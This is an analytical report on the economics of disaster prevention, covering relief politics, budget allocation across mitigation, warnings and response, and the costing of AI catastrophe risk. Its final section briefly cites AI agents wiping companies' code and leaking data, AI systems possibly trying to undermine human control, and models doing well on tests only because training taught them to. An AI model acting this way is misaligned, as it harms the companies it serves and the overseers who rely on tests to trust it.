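Most people favour prevention when researchers ask them directly. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. They found that 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention first, while 20 per cent chose relief. Support for prevention held up after people read a list of arguments for relief, and majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

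The survey also described an imaginary governor seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention gained the governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief. Healy and Malhotra found the opposite in real elections.

The survey's wording probably increased support for prevention. It defined prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", and few people would choose cleaning up after a disaster over avoiding it. But most mitigation only makes a disaster less costly.

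Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, found a more even split when they asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness, still far above its actual share of spending. People who had lived through disasters gave no more to preparedness than others did, but more patient people gave more.

Another of their questions suggests that voters pay little attention to the size of the return. They described a dam that would save $20 million in a flood, on a river that floods once every ten years, and varied its cost at random. Average support was 63 on a 100-point scale when the dam cost $14 million and only about 5 points higher when it cost $2 million, although the cheaper dam would save $10 per dollar spent in a single flood, instead of $1.40.

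Telling people about the benefits had a modest effect too. Some respondents read that more investment could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion, and they moved about $5 million of the $100 million from relief to preparedness. That claim is doubtful. The $7 billion figure is close to $100 billion divided by 15, so it may come from applying Healy and Malhotra's ratio to the entire storm. But that ratio is an average return on a small programme, so it doesn't justify such an estimate.

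The surveys and the election results are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom notice it. Both kinds of spending were equally visible in the survey, but in practice television covers relief, and nobody reports on the flood that a drainage scheme prevented. Legislators may also misjudge their voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief on a 2022 study, explains that legislators prefer to fund relief because they think the public cares more about it, although voters want more of both.

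Voters tend to support disaster prevention when asked directly in referendums. Gilens and colleagues found 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put on general election ballots since 1990. Nine passed (82 per cent), compared with 75 per cent of such referendums on all subjects. Eleven cases are too few to draw any conclusion from that difference, but they show that voters will approve large sums, including $400 million for dams and flood control in New Jersey.

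The election results deserve more weight than the surveys in explaining federal budgets, because a president gains nothing if people's support for mitigation doesn't affect how they vote. The surveys suggest that mitigation could win votes if politicians made it easier to see.

### Builders, owners and expected relief

Private owners and builders have their own reasons not to spend on mitigation. Suppose $5,000 of metal straps would hold a house's roof down in a hurricane and prevent $20,000 of damage over the life of the house. Buyers can't see the straps behind the plaster and will pay only $3,000 more for them. The builder would lose $2,000 by installing the straps and so leaves them out, even though they would return $4 per dollar. A landlord whose tenants own the furniture and a homeowner whose fireproof roof partly protects the neighbours have a similar problem, because each would pay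 the full cost and get only part of the benefit.

A building code solves this by making every builder pay. According to The Lever's *Protecting homes from the next climate firestorm*, Baylis and Boomhower concluded that so few people fireproof their homes voluntarily because of market failures, not because the work costs more than it saves. Yet many places at risk have no such code. Headwaters Economics' *Tracking western states' diverse approaches to wildfire building codes* lists Arizona, New Mexico, Idaho and Wyoming among the states without a statewide wildfire code, though local governments there can adopt their own.

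The months after a fire would be the cheapest time to build fire-resistant homes, since the houses are being rebuilt anyway. But survivors are often short of money and want to go home. In *Building wildfire-resistant homes after disasters will save billions*, Headwaters Economics describes how survivors and local leaders resist stricter codes because they fear extra costs and delays, and how some assume that a neighbourhood that has burned once won't burn again.

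Expected relief further weakens the motive to mitigate. In the invented river town, raising a house costs $75,000 and avoids damage worth about $87,000 at a 3.1 per cent discount rate. An owner who pays for all the damage should raise the house. But if the owner expects the government to cover more than about 14 per cent of it, raising the house costs more than it saves them, though it is still worthwhile for society. PreventionWeb's *Inviting danger* describes how federal disaster, insurance and infrastructure policies encourage people to build in exposed places in this way.

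Americans have had growing reason to expect federal help after a disaster. Healy and Malhotra calculate that federal relief rose from 11 cents per dollar of damage before the 1988 election to 59 cents before the 2004 election, although much of it went to farmers and local governments.

There is less evidence that people respond by taking fewer precautions. If they did, later damage should rise in counties that receive relief, but Healy and Malhotra found no significant effect, and Davlasheridze and colleagues found that recovery spending reduced damage. These studies could still miss the problem, because people everywhere may expect relief after seeing other counties get it, and comparing counties can't detect the effect of an expectation they all share.

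### BRIC

Much federal mitigation money has traditionally gone to places only after a disaster has struck them. FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) programme was meant to change this by offering competitive grants, from 2020, for protection before a disaster. FEMA funded the grants by setting aside a sum equal to up to 6 per cent of estimated federal spending after disasters.

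On April 4, 2025, FEMA announced that it was ending BRIC and cancelling applications from the 2020 to 2023 financial years. It called the programme wasteful and political, and said it was returning to its core mission of helping people recover. Twenty states sued that July. In August a federal judge in Massachusetts stopped FEMA from spending the money on other purposes while the case continued, and in December the judge ruled the termination unlawful.

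We can't tell from published ratios whether BRIC was wasteful. Its projects are too recent for a study like Petkov's, which needed up to 20 years of losses, and an average benefit of $6 per dollar for older grants is weak evidence about whether a particular pumping station is worth building. The politics are easier to follow, because no household lost a payment when the grants were cancelled. The states that had planned the projects were the ones that went to court.

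### How much of the gap each explanation can bear

The government spent $195 million a year on mitigation. If the return starts at $15 per dollar and falls as Healy and Malhotra's estimate implies, a rough calculation puts the break-even point, where another dollar spent would save only a dollar, at about 12 times that budget, or $2.3 billion a year. If the return starts at $3, as in Petkov's study, the budget should only have tripled, to about $600 million. The shortfall would then be $400 million a year instead of $2.1 billion, so overstated returns would account for about four-fifths of the larger figure.

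This share is imprecise because it relies on a guess about how quickly returns fall and applies a return from one set of counties and years to another. The remaining shortfall would be larger if the benefits included lives saved, and smaller at a 7 per cent discount rate. But even on the lower return, preparedness should have received about 16 per cent of federal disaster spending, and it received 6 per cent at most.

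Incentives have to explain that remainder. Unlike overstated returns, they can also explain why take-up of fireproofing is low even though its measured benefit is large, and why relief grew from $5 to $68 per person while preparedness spending stayed at a dollar or two for most of the period. Nothing suggests that mitigation became a worse investment in those years. Officials at FEMA's Oakland office gave Healy and Malhotra a simpler reason: after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992, the public criticized the government for failing to help the victims.

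## How should a limited budget be divided between mitigation, warning and response?

A government that wants to spend more on mitigation still has to decide how much more, because a dollar spent on raising houses can't also buy a river gauge or a rescue boat. Economists divide a budget by shifting money between uses until the next dollar would save the same amount in each. The published ratios can't be used to find this division, because they are averages and most were calculated without considering which other measures a town already has.

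### What the next dollar saves

Suppose a county has $5 million, and its engineers know what each further million would save. The figures are invented.

| Million spent | Mitigation saves | Warning saves | Response saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $14 million | $5 million | $3 million |
| Second | $8 million | $1.5 million | $1 million |
| Third | $4 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Fourth | $2.5 million | almost nothing | almost nothing |
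| Fifth | $1.5 million | almost nothing | almost nothing |

A 6 to 1 average return on mitigation, like the one for American federal grants, is not a reason to spend the whole budget on it. If the county spends all $5 million on mitigation, it saves $30 million, or $6 per dollar. The first million spent on warning saves $5 per dollar, and the first million spent on response saves $3. But the last $2 million spent on mitigation saves only $4 million. If the county spends $1 million of that on warning and $1 million on response, it saves $8 million instead, and the total rises to $34 million.

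In symbols, let S be the total saving and m, w and r the sums spent on mitigation, warning and response. The best division satisfies

∂S/∂m = ∂S/∂w = ∂S/∂r = λ

Each of the first three terms is the extra saving from one more dollar in that use, and λ is the saving from one more dollar of budget. The county's last millions return 4, 5 and 3 instead of equal amounts because it spends in whole millions. A use whose first dollar returns less than λ should get nothing. If λ is above 1, the total budget is too small. The county's next million would go to mitigation and save $2.5 million, so it should ask for more money.

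### Lowering the chance of a loss or its size

*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) distinguishes self-protection, which lowers the probability of a loss, from self-insurance, which lowers its size. Safer wiring, for example, is self-protection because it makes a fire less likely, while a sprinkler is self-insurance because it makes a fire smaller.

Engineers can say quite precisely at which step each measure reduces flood damage. *Risk-Based Evaluation of Flood Warning and Preparedness Systems* (Haimes, Li and colleagues, 1995), a study for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, starts from the usual three curves for flow, water height and damage. A higher reservoir changes how often a large flow comes down the river. A levee changes how high the water stands on the land at a given flow. A warning changes only how much damage the water does at a given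 height. Reservoirs and levees are therefore mostly self-protection, and warnings are self-insurance.

Measures that make a disaster less likely and measures that make it less damaging each reduce the value of the other, even when they have no physical connection, because expected loss is probability times size. Suppose a town has a 2 per cent yearly chance of losing $50 million, an expected loss of $1 million a year. Halving either the chance or the size of the loss saves $500,000 a year. Doing both saves $750,000, not $1 million, because the second measure halves an expected loss that the first has already cut to $500,000.

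If a flood comes, a town that halved the chance of flooding still loses $50 million, while one that halved the damage loses $25 million. A town that could not recover from a $50 million loss should therefore prefer to halve the damage, even though the expected savings are equal.

### Complements and substitutes

Two measures are complements if having one makes the other worth more, and substitutes if it makes the other worth less. Training and warnings seem to be complements, since warnings saved the German households money only when they knew what to do. Strong buildings and warnings tend to be substitutes, because strong buildings leave less damage for a warning to prevent.

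A hypothetical town shows how much this can matter. Its expected loss from disasters over the coming decades is $100 million. Hardening its buildings costs $10 million and reduces that loss by 40 per cent. A warning system costs $5 million and reduces whatever loss remains by 5 per cent. Training people costs another $3 million and raises the warning system's reduction to 20 per cent, but saves nothing without the system.

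| The town buys | It already has | Cost | Extra saving | Return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Nothing | $5 million | $5 million | 1.0 |
| Warning and training | Nothing | $8 million | $20 million | 2.5 |
| Warning and training | Hardening | $8 million | $12 million | 1.5 |
| Hardening | Nothing | $10 million | $40 million | 4.0 |
| Hardening | Warning and training | $10 million | $32 million | 3.2 |
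| Warning | Hardening | $5 million | $3 million | 0.6 |
| Training | Warning | $3 million | $15 million | 5.0 |

Buying all the measures costs $18 million and saves $52 million, regardless of the order. The order changes only how much of the savings is attributed to each measure, unless the money runs out first. If two departments each report the savings from their own work as though the other did not exist, their figures will add up to $60 million.

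With $10 million, the town should harden its buildings. With $15 million, it should do the same and give back the rest, because adding a warning system without training would return only 60 cents per dollar. With $18 million, it should buy hardening, a warning system and training. A planner who evaluates one purchase at a time would stop after hardening, because neither the warning system nor the training looks worth buying without the other, yet together they return $1.50 per dollar. Planners should therefore compare packages, and recalculate what remains after each purchase.

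The warning and its training cost more than they save once hardening removes more than 60 per cent of the loss, because 20 per cent of the remainder is then less than their $8 million cost. This threshold assumes that a warning always saves the same share of the remaining loss, but in a real town that share depends on which losses the hardening prevents. Roof straps protect the structure but leave the car and furniture at risk, so they would barely reduce what a warning could save. Raising a house also lifts the furniture out of the water, so a warning would save less than the example suggests.

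### Levees and warnings in Moorefield

Moorefield, West Virginia, flooded badly in 1936, 1949 and 1985. Haimes and colleagues used Army Corps data from the town to compare four options: doing nothing, a warning system, levees and floodwalls that hold back a once-in-50-years flood, and both together.

Their figures for expected damage, calculated in the technical volume of the same study (Haimes, Li and colleagues, 1996), contain a mistake. The calculation uses the yearly chance that damage exceeds each level as if it were the chance of exactly that level. As a result, a warning prevents 58 per cent of the damage on average, even though they assume it prevents at most 37 per cent in any flood. The last column of the table instead uses the area under their curves, which is the standard definition of expected annual damage.

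| Option | Yearly cost | Yearly damage, as published | Yearly damage, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $377,000 | $154,000 |
| Warning | $50,000 | $159,000 | $100,000 |
| Levees and floodwalls | $865,000 | $204,000 | $81,000 |
| Both | $915,000 | $84,000 | $52,000 |

The warning system returns $1.07 per dollar by itself and 58 cents once the levees are built, using the recalculated figures. Using the published figures, it returns $4.36 without the levees and $2.40 with them. In both cases the levees reduce the warning system's return by almost half, much as hardening did in the invented town.

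The levees do badly on either set of figures. They return 8 cents per dollar if built alone and 6 cents if a warning system is already in place, or 20 and 9 cents on the published numbers. In a town that expects $154,000 of damage a year, a structure costing $865,000 a year could not pay for itself even by preventing all that damage. It would need other benefits, such as saving lives.

Haimes and colleagues conclude that levees without a warning system are inefficient, because a warning alone costs less and leaves less damage. That argument no longer holds after the correction, because the levees now leave less damage than the warning does. Haimes and colleagues also count the combination as efficient, but only in the sense that no other option beats it on both cost and damage. The combination passes this weak test even though the levees add $865,000 a year to the cost and prevent only a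 further $48,000 of damage.

The warning's estimated return depends largely on assumptions that Haimes and colleagues made about its cost, the share of damage it prevents and how many residents respond. They assumed that every resident would respond. If only half did, the return would fall to about 54 cents.

One of their results still holds after the correction. In floods large enough to come less than once a century, average damage would be about $6.7 million with no protection, $5.7 million with the levees and a little over $4 million with the warning. Such a flood goes over levees built for smaller ones, but people who have been warned can still carry things upstairs. A town that is mainly worried about the worst floods may therefore want to spend relatively more on warnings than its expected damage implies.

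### Better forecasts or long-lived protection?

Molina and Rudik report that, across the United States, improvements in hurricane forecasts since 2007 have saved half as much as the economist Stephie Fried estimated for the best long-term investment in storm protection.

*Seawalls and Stilts* (Fried, 2022) models an economy in which storms strike households and firms at random, and each can buy protection such as seawalls, storm drains or wind-proof garage doors. Nobody keeps national records of this spending, so Fried inferred how well it works from research showing that places with frequent storms often suffer less damage in each one. In the model, this protection makes up about 1 per cent of the country's capital. Fried put its value at roughly $800 billion in a comment reprinted in ASU's *Adaptation could reduce damage from climate-driven storms by a third* (2021).

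As storms get worse, people in the model buy more protection. In the working-paper version (Fried, 2021), this cuts the extra damage from climate change by about a third, but it cuts the overall cost to households by only 11 per cent because they have to pay for the protection.

Molina and Rudik's "half" seems to come from comparing their own 19 per cent with Fried's third. Their 19 per cent already allows for the cost of preparing, so Fried's 11 per cent is the closer match, and on that comparison forecasts do better. Even this comparison is flawed, because the 19 per cent is a share of what recent hurricanes cost, while Fried's 11 per cent is a share of what climate change will add to the cost of future storms of many kinds. Neither figure measures what another dollar would achieve.

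Molina and Rudik also argue that accurate forecasts matter more in the United States because the country has built so little long-term protection. This implies that forecasts and protection are substitutes, which is plausible, but they don't test it. If so, a large programme of seawalls should lower the value of further work on forecasts.

In Fried's model, the prospect of federal disaster aid reduces mitigation by 5 per cent when protection isn't subsidised. This adds $3.2 billion a year to storm damage, or about 40 cents for each dollar of FEMA's storm aid. In a passage that Healthcare Economist quotes, Ehrlich and Becker describe the same problem with private insurance, which usually discourages self-protection when premiums don't reflect it. In Fried's model, existing federal subsidies for protection more than make up for the effect of aid. A government that pays generously for recovery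 therefore has an extra reason to subsidise mitigation.

### Stocks, contracts and trained staff

Aid agencies face a similar choice between spending before an emergency and spending during one. Their preparedness makes the response cheaper and faster, but it doesn't make a cyclone less damaging.

UNICEF/WFP (2015), a Boston Consulting Group study for the United Nations' children's and food agencies, examined 49 such investments in Chad, Pakistan and Madagascar. They cost $5.6 million and were expected to save $12 million in later emergencies, or $2.10 per dollar. On average they also brought help more than a week sooner. One project accounts for much of the saving. Repairing an airstrip at Tissi, in Chad, cost $680,000 and saved $5.2 million by letting planes replace helicopters in the rainy season. Without that project, the average return drops to about $1.40 per dollar.

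Stocks of imported goods returned $1.60 to $2.00 per dollar, mainly because an agency that buys early can ship by sea instead of by air. Goods that local markets already sold usually returned less than a dollar, so the study advises keeping only enough of them for the first days. Advance contracts with suppliers saved time, but their effect on cost was unpredictable, because some fixed a price below the market's and others included an extra charge for guaranteeing the price.

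The consultants take the high average return as a sign that agencies should invest more. They write that an average near 1 would indicate that preparedness had fully dealt with the risk. This confuses the average return with the return on the next dollar, since an average of 1 would mean that agencies had spent far too much. The study's better evidence for investing more is that most stocks proved to be well below the most profitable level when the consultants varied their size.

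The newest figures come from *Updated Return on Investment for Preparedness to Respond study* (Meyer, Calo and Sen, 2026), which covers 19 of the World Food Programme's activities. The average return was $3.40 per dollar, and help arrived 25 days sooner.

| Investment | Return per dollar | Days saved per emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Local stocks of food and other goods | 1.3 | 65 |
| Staging areas and a repaired road | 2.0 | 14 |
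| Help for governments' own systems | 2.3 | 5 |
| Cash and other help before a forecast disaster | 3.5 | 59 |
| Early warning and data systems | 3.7 | 14 |
| Emergency training for staff worldwide | 10 | not given |
| An app through which people register for aid | 19 | 19 |

The agency studied its own work and did not choose the cases at random. Every case with a financial estimate had a positive return, whereas a quarter of those in 2015 did not. The return Meyer and colleagues report is 80 cents higher than the $2.60 found in an earlier study, but this is little evidence that preparedness has become a better investment. The rise seems to come largely from the training and the app, global programmes of a kind that the earlier studies left out. The first five rows of the table, which cover work in particular countries, still average about $2.60.

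Local stocks have the lowest financial return and save the most days of any investment in the table. To rank them against early warning, an agency has to decide how much a day saved is worth. Suppose it has $1 million, expects one emergency, and could get the table's average results at that scale. Local stocks would save $1.3 million and 65 days, and early warning $3.7 million and 14 days. Choosing the stocks would mean giving up $2.4 million to arrive 51 days earlier, or about $47,000 a day. For food aid to a large population, that could be cheap. The UN agencies refused on principle to put a money value on lives, so their financial returns leave out the main benefit of speed, and a return below 1 doesn't show that a stock of food is a mistake. In a milder case from WFP's annex to the study, a staging area cost $8.2 million and saved only $9.4 million, but removed one to two weeks of delay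 each time the agency used it.

The investments also depend on each other. According to the 2015 study, well-placed supplies achieve little if staff lack training or no local partner has agreed to hand them out. In Malawi, the early warning system saved money because the agency used it to decide when to move food and fuel into place, which it could do only with warehouses and money at hand. An agency that values the warning and the stocks separately may count some of the same savings twice. Releasing cash in response to a forecast links warning and response most closely, and if the funding is agreed beforehand, the agency can get the money within minutes instead of months.

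### When response deserves more

A levee protects one place from one hazard, but a rescue team can go anywhere. Suppose an earthquake will strike one of ten towns and nobody knows which. Hardening a town costs $10 million and saves $40 million if the earthquake strikes there. Hardening all ten would cost $100 million and still save only $40 million. A mobile medical and rescue team that costs $10 million and saves $15 million wherever it goes returns $1.50 per dollar, although hardening the right town would save much more. If seismologists could narrow the list to two towns, hardening both would return $2 per dollar and be a better investment than the team.

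Sharing also makes supplies cheaper. If ten countries each have a 10 per cent chance of an emergency in a given year, they need ten stocks if each keeps its own. If their emergencies are independent, two shared stocks would be enough in 93 per cent of years. The assumption of independence is the weak point, since one drought can strike several neighbours at once and exhaust the shared stocks. Meyer and colleagues describe a shared global facility that buys food before any particular country asks for it and delivers it about 100 days sooner.

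Supplies that serve several hazards are also less likely to sit unused. The 2015 study gives the example of a country with a 10 per cent yearly chance of a cyclone. A stock that is useful only after cyclones has a 10 per cent chance of being needed. If it also serves in a drought, with a chance of 40 per cent, the combined chance is

1 − (0.9 × 0.6) = 46 per cent

and if it serves in floods as well, with a chance of 70 per cent, it rises to 84 per cent. Tents and water purifiers suit such a country better than equipment for one kind of disaster, and they may suit it better than a sea wall that does nothing in a drought.

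Response should also get more of the budget where mitigation is expensive for what it protects, as in Moorefield. A town pays for a levee every year whether or not the river rises, but it pays for most of a rescue only when people need rescuing. This difference favours response more when disasters are rarer, as long as the town keeps enough trained people and equipment to start quickly.

The argument is weaker for disasters that kill quickly. Hunger builds over months in a drought, so food that arrives 65 days sooner can reach people before they starve. A building that collapses in an earthquake can kill the people inside within seconds, before any response could reach them.

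## Can a return be calculated for spending against AI catastrophe?

Nobody can yet calculate a benefit-cost ratio for preventing an AI catastrophe as engineers do for a levee. There is no record of such catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency, and nobody has measured how much any safety measure lowers the chance of one. Economists have instead asked how much it is worth paying to reduce an assumed risk, and how much risk a programme would have to remove to repay its cost.

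By the best-known calculation of the first kind, the United States should probably spend at least 1 per cent of its national income a year against AI catastrophe. The model seems to understate the cost by a factor of ten. With the full cost included, heavy spending still makes sense at a risk of 5 per cent, but not at the model's baseline of 1 per cent.

### The missing numbers

Calculating the ratios for floods and earthquakes requires knowing how often events of each size occur, how much damage each does, and how much the protective measure reduces that damage.

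Small AI failures already happen often enough to count. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) lists cases in which AI agents wiped companies' code and leaked sensitive data. With a few more years of records, an insurer could probably estimate the yearly cost of such accidents. But those records would be of little use in estimating the chance of a catastrophe that kills millions of people. Engineers estimate the chance of floods larger than any on record by extrapolating from smaller floods on the same river, but there is no reason to think the chance of human extinction can be extrapolated from the frequency of deleted databases.

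Testing AI systems hasn't filled the gap. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that no settled methods exist for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the tests.

Damage is the easiest of the three to estimate, because estimating it doesn't require a real disaster. The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The exercise would resemble the simulations behind the American mitigation studies, and would give a cost for each imagined disaster but not a measured frequency.

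The effect of protective measures is the hardest to estimate. After a flood, researchers can compare raised houses with unraised ones, but they cannot compare worlds with and without AI safety research. Expert opinion is a poor substitute. For RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 24 American experts assessed 11 categories of measures over three rounds in early 2025. They had little optimism that most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and grew more sceptical as the rounds went on. Even optimistic assessments of feasibility and desirability would not show how much risk the measures would remove.

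Economists have to assume the missing numbers in their models. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that moves computing power from its customers to safety research. The shift cuts the chance of catastrophe by 24 percentage points (from 75 to 51 per cent) under one starting assumption, and by 11 points (from 25 to 14 per cent) under another. Both results also depend on an assumed link between research and safety.

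### What would people pay to avoid a 1 per cent risk?

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts by comparing AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. The United States lost almost 4 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP, the economy's yearly output) as people limited their activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least that large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

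The comparison is suggestive but loose. Jones concedes that there is little reason to think 4 per cent was the right amount. The 0.3 per cent is also the share of people who died despite the precautions, whereas the benefit of the precautions is the number of deaths they prevented.

The main argument uses the value of a statistical life, which Jones takes to be $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). Spread over 10 to 20 years, this comes to roughly 5 to 10 per cent of income a year. That is the most people should pay to remove the whole risk, so the amount worth spending also depends on how much of the risk the money can remove.

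Jones assumes that the risk falls with spending according to

risk = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)ᴳ]

where G is total spending, measured in years of GDP. (The notation is slightly simplified.) The symbols stand for three guesses:

- δ₀ is the chance of extinction with no spending, 1 per cent in the baseline.
- φ is the share of that risk that any amount of money could remove, set at half.
- ξ is the share of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would remove, also set at half.

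The risk comes once, after ten years of spending. The baseline counts only people alive today.

Optimal spending in this baseline is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. To allow for uncertainty, Jones ran the model 10 million times with random values, including a risk anywhere from 0 to 2 per cent. The optimal share averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. In a third of the runs, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. When Jones let the risk range up to 10 per cent, the average rose to 20.7 per cent of GDP.

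In an interview for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) put the 1 per cent figure at more than $310 billion a year, and Jones said the right number was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

### Ten years of spending at the price of one

Jones's baseline result fails an ordinary benefit-cost test. Giving up 15.8 per cent of $85,000 a year costs each person about $134,000 over ten years. In return, the risk of extinction falls from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $33,000, or about a quarter of the cost.

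The problem seems to be mismatched units in the March 2025 working paper. The model treats the decade as a single period, in which all ten years of spending reduce the risk. But it measures the value of a life in years of income, and on that scale its equation counts the cost of only one year of spending. The table shows the solution as published and with the cost of all ten years counted. The last two rows apply both versions to higher risks.

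| Assumptions | Optimal share of GDP, Jones's equation | With all ten years charged |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 1% risk | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0 |
| A year of GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | about 5% |
| 5% risk | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% risk | 40% | 15.8% |

With the full cost included, the baseline justifies spending only if the risk is above about 2.4 per cent, and most of the random simulations would give optimal spending of zero. This weakens the claim that a 1 per cent risk justifies very large sums, but there is still a case for them because many experts think the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question.

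### How much do the first dollars buy?

The answer depends even more on what the first dollars achieve. Before solving the full model, Jones makes a quicker estimate, which assumes that spending 1 per cent more on safety always lowers the risk by 0.01 per cent of its level. Multiplying this elasticity of 0.01 by a 1 per cent risk and a life worth 180 years of consumption gives

0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8 per cent

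of GDP. This needs the same correction, since 1.8 per cent of one year's income, spread over a decade, is 0.18 per cent a year. That is still about $56 billion a year for the United States, whereas the full model, once corrected, gives nothing for the same 1 per cent risk.

The two results differ because of their assumptions about small budgets. With a constant elasticity, the first few billion dollars are extremely productive, so some spending is always worthwhile. In the full model, the first dollar is only slightly more productive than the average dollar when spending totals one year of GDP. Disaster budgets suggest that returns often start high and fall, as when a town raises its lowest houses first, but no one has measured how returns change with spending on AI safety.

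Danial Lashkari, an economist at the New York Federal Reserve, compared these estimates in his 2025 conference slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. The quick formula justifies spending about $1,000 per person, while the full model justifies nearly $14,000. Lashkari put question marks next to the elasticity of 0.01. The elasticity in the model's baseline solution is 0.275, 27 times as high.

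Lashkari praised the paper as bold and its assumptions as transparent, but doubted the parallel with the pandemic. Covid caused identifiable deaths, and the cost of reducing them was well defined. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what the money would buy. Most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how fast companies develop it, so their cost includes benefits of AI that are delayed or lost. Jones's model includes spending on safety but does not account for this delay.

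In the slides, Lashkari also questions the survey of AI researchers. The answers may reflect overconfidence or the wording of the questions. Lashkari quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI society, who objected that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people already worried about extinction. These are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages, though they don't show that the true risk is lower.

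Distrusting the percentages need not mean spending less. Lashkari raises the possibility of ambiguity aversion, which means disliking a gamble more when its odds are unknown. An ambiguity-averse government might choose the policy with the best outcome under the worst plausible probability. If experts' estimates ranged from 0.1 to 10 per cent, it would plan for 10 per cent.

A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), a forum post about Jones's paper, asked how much each dollar was supposed to reduce the risk. The commenter also feared that spending $100 billion a year could do harm, since people in the field already accuse one another of making the danger worse. Jones's formula excludes this possibility because it assumes that more spending always lowers the risk. Spending on research could have a negative return if it also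 helped companies build dangerous systems sooner, whereas spending on raising a house is much less likely to do harm.

### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis avoids guessing the effect of a programme by working backwards from its cost. The rule is

required fall in probability = cost of the programme / loss if the catastrophe happens

Suppose a government spends $10 billion to prevent a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. To break even, the programme must lower the chance of that catastrophe by at least 1 percentage point ($10 billion divided by $1 trillion), for example from 5 to 4 per cent or from 1 per cent to zero.

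How hard it is to achieve the required fall of one percentage point depends on the initial risk. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, the programme must remove a twentieth of the risk. If the chance is 2 per cent, it must remove half. If it is 0.5 per cent, even a perfect programme can't repay its cost unless it brings other benefits. The required fall is also larger if the loss would come later. For a loss 20 years after the spending, it rises to 1.8 points at a 3.1 per cent discount rate and 3.9 points at 7 per cent.

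The size of the loss matters most of all. The table keeps the cost at $10 billion and ignores discounting.

| What the programme might prevent | Loss | What it must achieve to break even |
|---|---|---|
| A software outage like CrowdStrike's in 2024 | $5 billion to US firms | Prevent two of them |
| The catastrophe in the example | $1 trillion | Lower its chance by 1 percentage point |
| The death of everyone in the United States | 340 million lives at $10 million each | Lower its chance by about 3 in a million |

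The security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disabled Windows computers around the world. Jackson puts the total cost at about $13 billion. It wasn't an AI accident, but it gives an idea of what a widespread software failure can cost.

Jackson had used such analogies before, with David Frelinger, in *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, which the research organisation RAND published in October 2025. RAND says the study explores what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. Jackson and Frelinger based plausible AI scenarios on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. The scenarios' costs range from millions of dollars to billions or more.

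Jackson argues in a later paper that the smaller incidents deserve attention of their own, because their costs could add up to a very large total if they became common. Under the break-even rule, a measure that limits outages has to work repeatedly, and its owner can check whether it does, whereas a measure against extinction has to shift a probability by an amount that nobody could observe.

Society Speaks (2026), a discussion website, describes another study that uses break-even analysis to assess whether a major national investment in trustworthy AI research could be justified under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. A $10 billion programme would be about three times the roughly $3.3 billion that the federal government spent on all non-defence AI research in the 2025 financial year, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*. Still, it would cost only about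 $29 per American, so if it saved lives in the way the last row of the table describes, it would need to lower each person's risk of death only slightly to break even.

### The case without future generations

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a general version of this argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, which Jones cites. Many people who want more spending to prevent nuclear war, pandemics and AI catastrophe are longtermists, who give great weight to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need to accept this view to justify more spending, because the catastrophes could also kill billions of people alive now, and ordinary benefit-cost analysis already counts those deaths.

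Suppose a catastrophe would kill all Americans, and a programme lowers its probability by 1 in 100,000. The programme would save an expected 3,400 lives, worth $34 billion at $10 million each. By the same standard, a government that would spend $34 billion to prevent 3,400 road deaths should spend as much on this programme.

They also think the longtermist argument justifies too much. If future generations count for almost everything, people today should accept extreme sacrifices for a tiny reduction in extinction risk, which a democratic government couldn't ask of its voters. The ordinary method limits these sacrifices because it puts a finite value on each expected death prevented.

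This is a good answer to the objection that the case for spending depends on unusual ethics, but it doesn't establish that a particular programme lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. In Jones's baseline, $10 billion would lower the risk of extinction by only about 1 in a million, a third of the reduction needed to break even. If AI safety research is so neglected that the first $10 billion would reduce the risk by ten times as much, the programme would return almost $4 per dollar. Reasonable people could hold either view, and they would be disagreeing about how effective the spending is, not about the value of future people.

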